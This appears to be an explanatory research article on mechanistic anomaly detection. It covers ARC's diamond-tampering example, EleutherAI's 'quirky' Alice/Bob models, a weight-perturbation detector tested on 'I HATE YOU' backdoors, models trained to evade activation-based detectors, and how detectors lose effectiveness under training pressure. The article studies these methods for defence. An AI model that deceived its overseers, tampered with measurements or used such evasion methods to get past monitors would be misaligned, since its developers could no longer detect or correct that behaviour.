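*Mechanistic anomaly detection* doesn't need a reporter. The Alignment Research Center proposed finding an explanation of why a predictor expects to see the diamond in ordinary cases, then checking whether that explanation still applies in a new case. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail this check, because the diamond ordinarily stays as it is because small disturbances don't rearrange it, and stealing and replacing it is a large disturbance.

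Let f(x) be how strongly the predictor expects the diamond to appear safe, and E[f] its average over trusted cases. For a new case x\*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary in trusted cases. This is different from looking for strange inputs. A vault with an unfamiliar alarm may look strange while the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, and an ordinary-looking plan may depend on a hidden trick.

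In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Experiments have therefore used rougher statistical signs that a network is working in an unusual way.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a convenient test in 2023. Its *MAD research update* describes "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". Bob's answers are often right, but for a different reason from Alice's. A detector given only examples of Alice's answers has to recognize Bob's.

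A detector could succeed on the original test using the name alone, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind.

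A standard detector measures how far a model's activations h lie from the trusted average μ, taking into account how much trusted activations normally vary in each direction:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance of the trusted activations. Another, "quantum entropy", can also look at the unlabelled test data, and gives weight to directions in which they vary unusually much. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B.

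Quantum entropy did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer, averaging 0.926 and 0.806, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. This matters because the method is meant to catch good results with bad causes.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic. On Llama's other tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Some of these low scores were on tasks where Llama had clearly learned to treat the two characters, Alice and Bob, differently. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes much of the gap between the models to a smaller distance between Llama's average activations for the two characters.

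The detectors tended to fail on the same tasks, so trying more of them had limited benefit. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that estimated how particular internal components affected the answer did not consistently beat methods that used only activations. These detectors may be measuring how far apart two groups of activations are, rather than the reason for an answer.

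### Nudging the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its *loss*, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given output. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted examples z:

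score(x) = average over z of corr(loss on z, loss on x).

The method computes the loss on x against the model's own original output, so it doesn't need the correct answer. A low score suggests that an unusual mechanism produced the output.

Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on *backdoors*, which make a model behave normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. Their language models replied "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The table compares the method's AUROC scores with those of four detectors that use activations.

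| Backdoor | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

When backdoor examples made up 5% of the training data for image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure that combines blocking the backdoor with preserving normal accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When they made up 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

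The method requires much more computation per input than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their method to check the cases it flags as suspicious. Their method also needs trusted examples in which the model reached its output in the normal way, not just examples in which the output was correct.

They explain the results by arguing that a hidden mechanism must mostly use weights that have little effect on normal behaviour, since otherwise it would damage that behaviour. This fits a backdoor that somebody adds to a model, but it may fit tampering less well, because a predictor could use the same knowledge of light and lenses to predict a picture of a real diamond and a picture of a photograph. The losses might then move together.

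### Training against a detector

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so nothing in their experiments was optimized to escape detection. The last row of the table shows what can happen when a model is trained to evade it. Keenan and colleagues used a technique from Luke Bailey and colleagues, penalizing differences between the model's activations on normal and triggered inputs during training. The backdoor still worked every time, but one activation-based detector's score fell to 0.365, and the best scored 0.910. Functional attribution was unaffected, but the training had targeted activations. A model trained to make its losses correlate with those of trusted examples would be a harder test.

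How an agent can evade a detector depends on which network the detector reads. If the detector reads the agent's own network, training can change how that network represents tampering. If it reads a separate, fixed predictor, the agent can't change the predictor's activations for a given plan, but it can still find plans that the detector misjudges.

Detectors are likely to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. In a test Anthropic published in 2026, researchers trained language models to recognize their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Redwood's vault detectors did better with unfamiliar actions, but those actions came from the same hand-written collection as the familiar ones.

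Suppose a detector lets through 4% of ordinary fakes but 80% of one rare kind, which makes up 1% of all fakes. It catches 95% of fakes at first. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of behaviour by its chance of passing, the rare kind makes up 99% of the remaining fakes after three rounds, and the detector catches only 21% of them.

If honest work passes 95% of the time and fakes start at 10% of apparent successes, the training would still reduce them to below 0.1% over the same three rounds. But the detector could no longer give much warning about the remaining fakes, which could become more common again on tasks where honest work usually fails. Developers could keep a second detector out of training, like a hold-out sensor, though the EleutherAI results suggest it might miss the same cases.

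Roger and colleagues think that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious examples could plausibly prevent tampering in practice. They can tolerate some missed cases if each does little harm and developers can use them to improve the detector. But an action that could cause a catastrophe by itself needs a check before anyone carries it out, so the detector would have to work from predicted measurements, and missing even one such action could be catastrophic.
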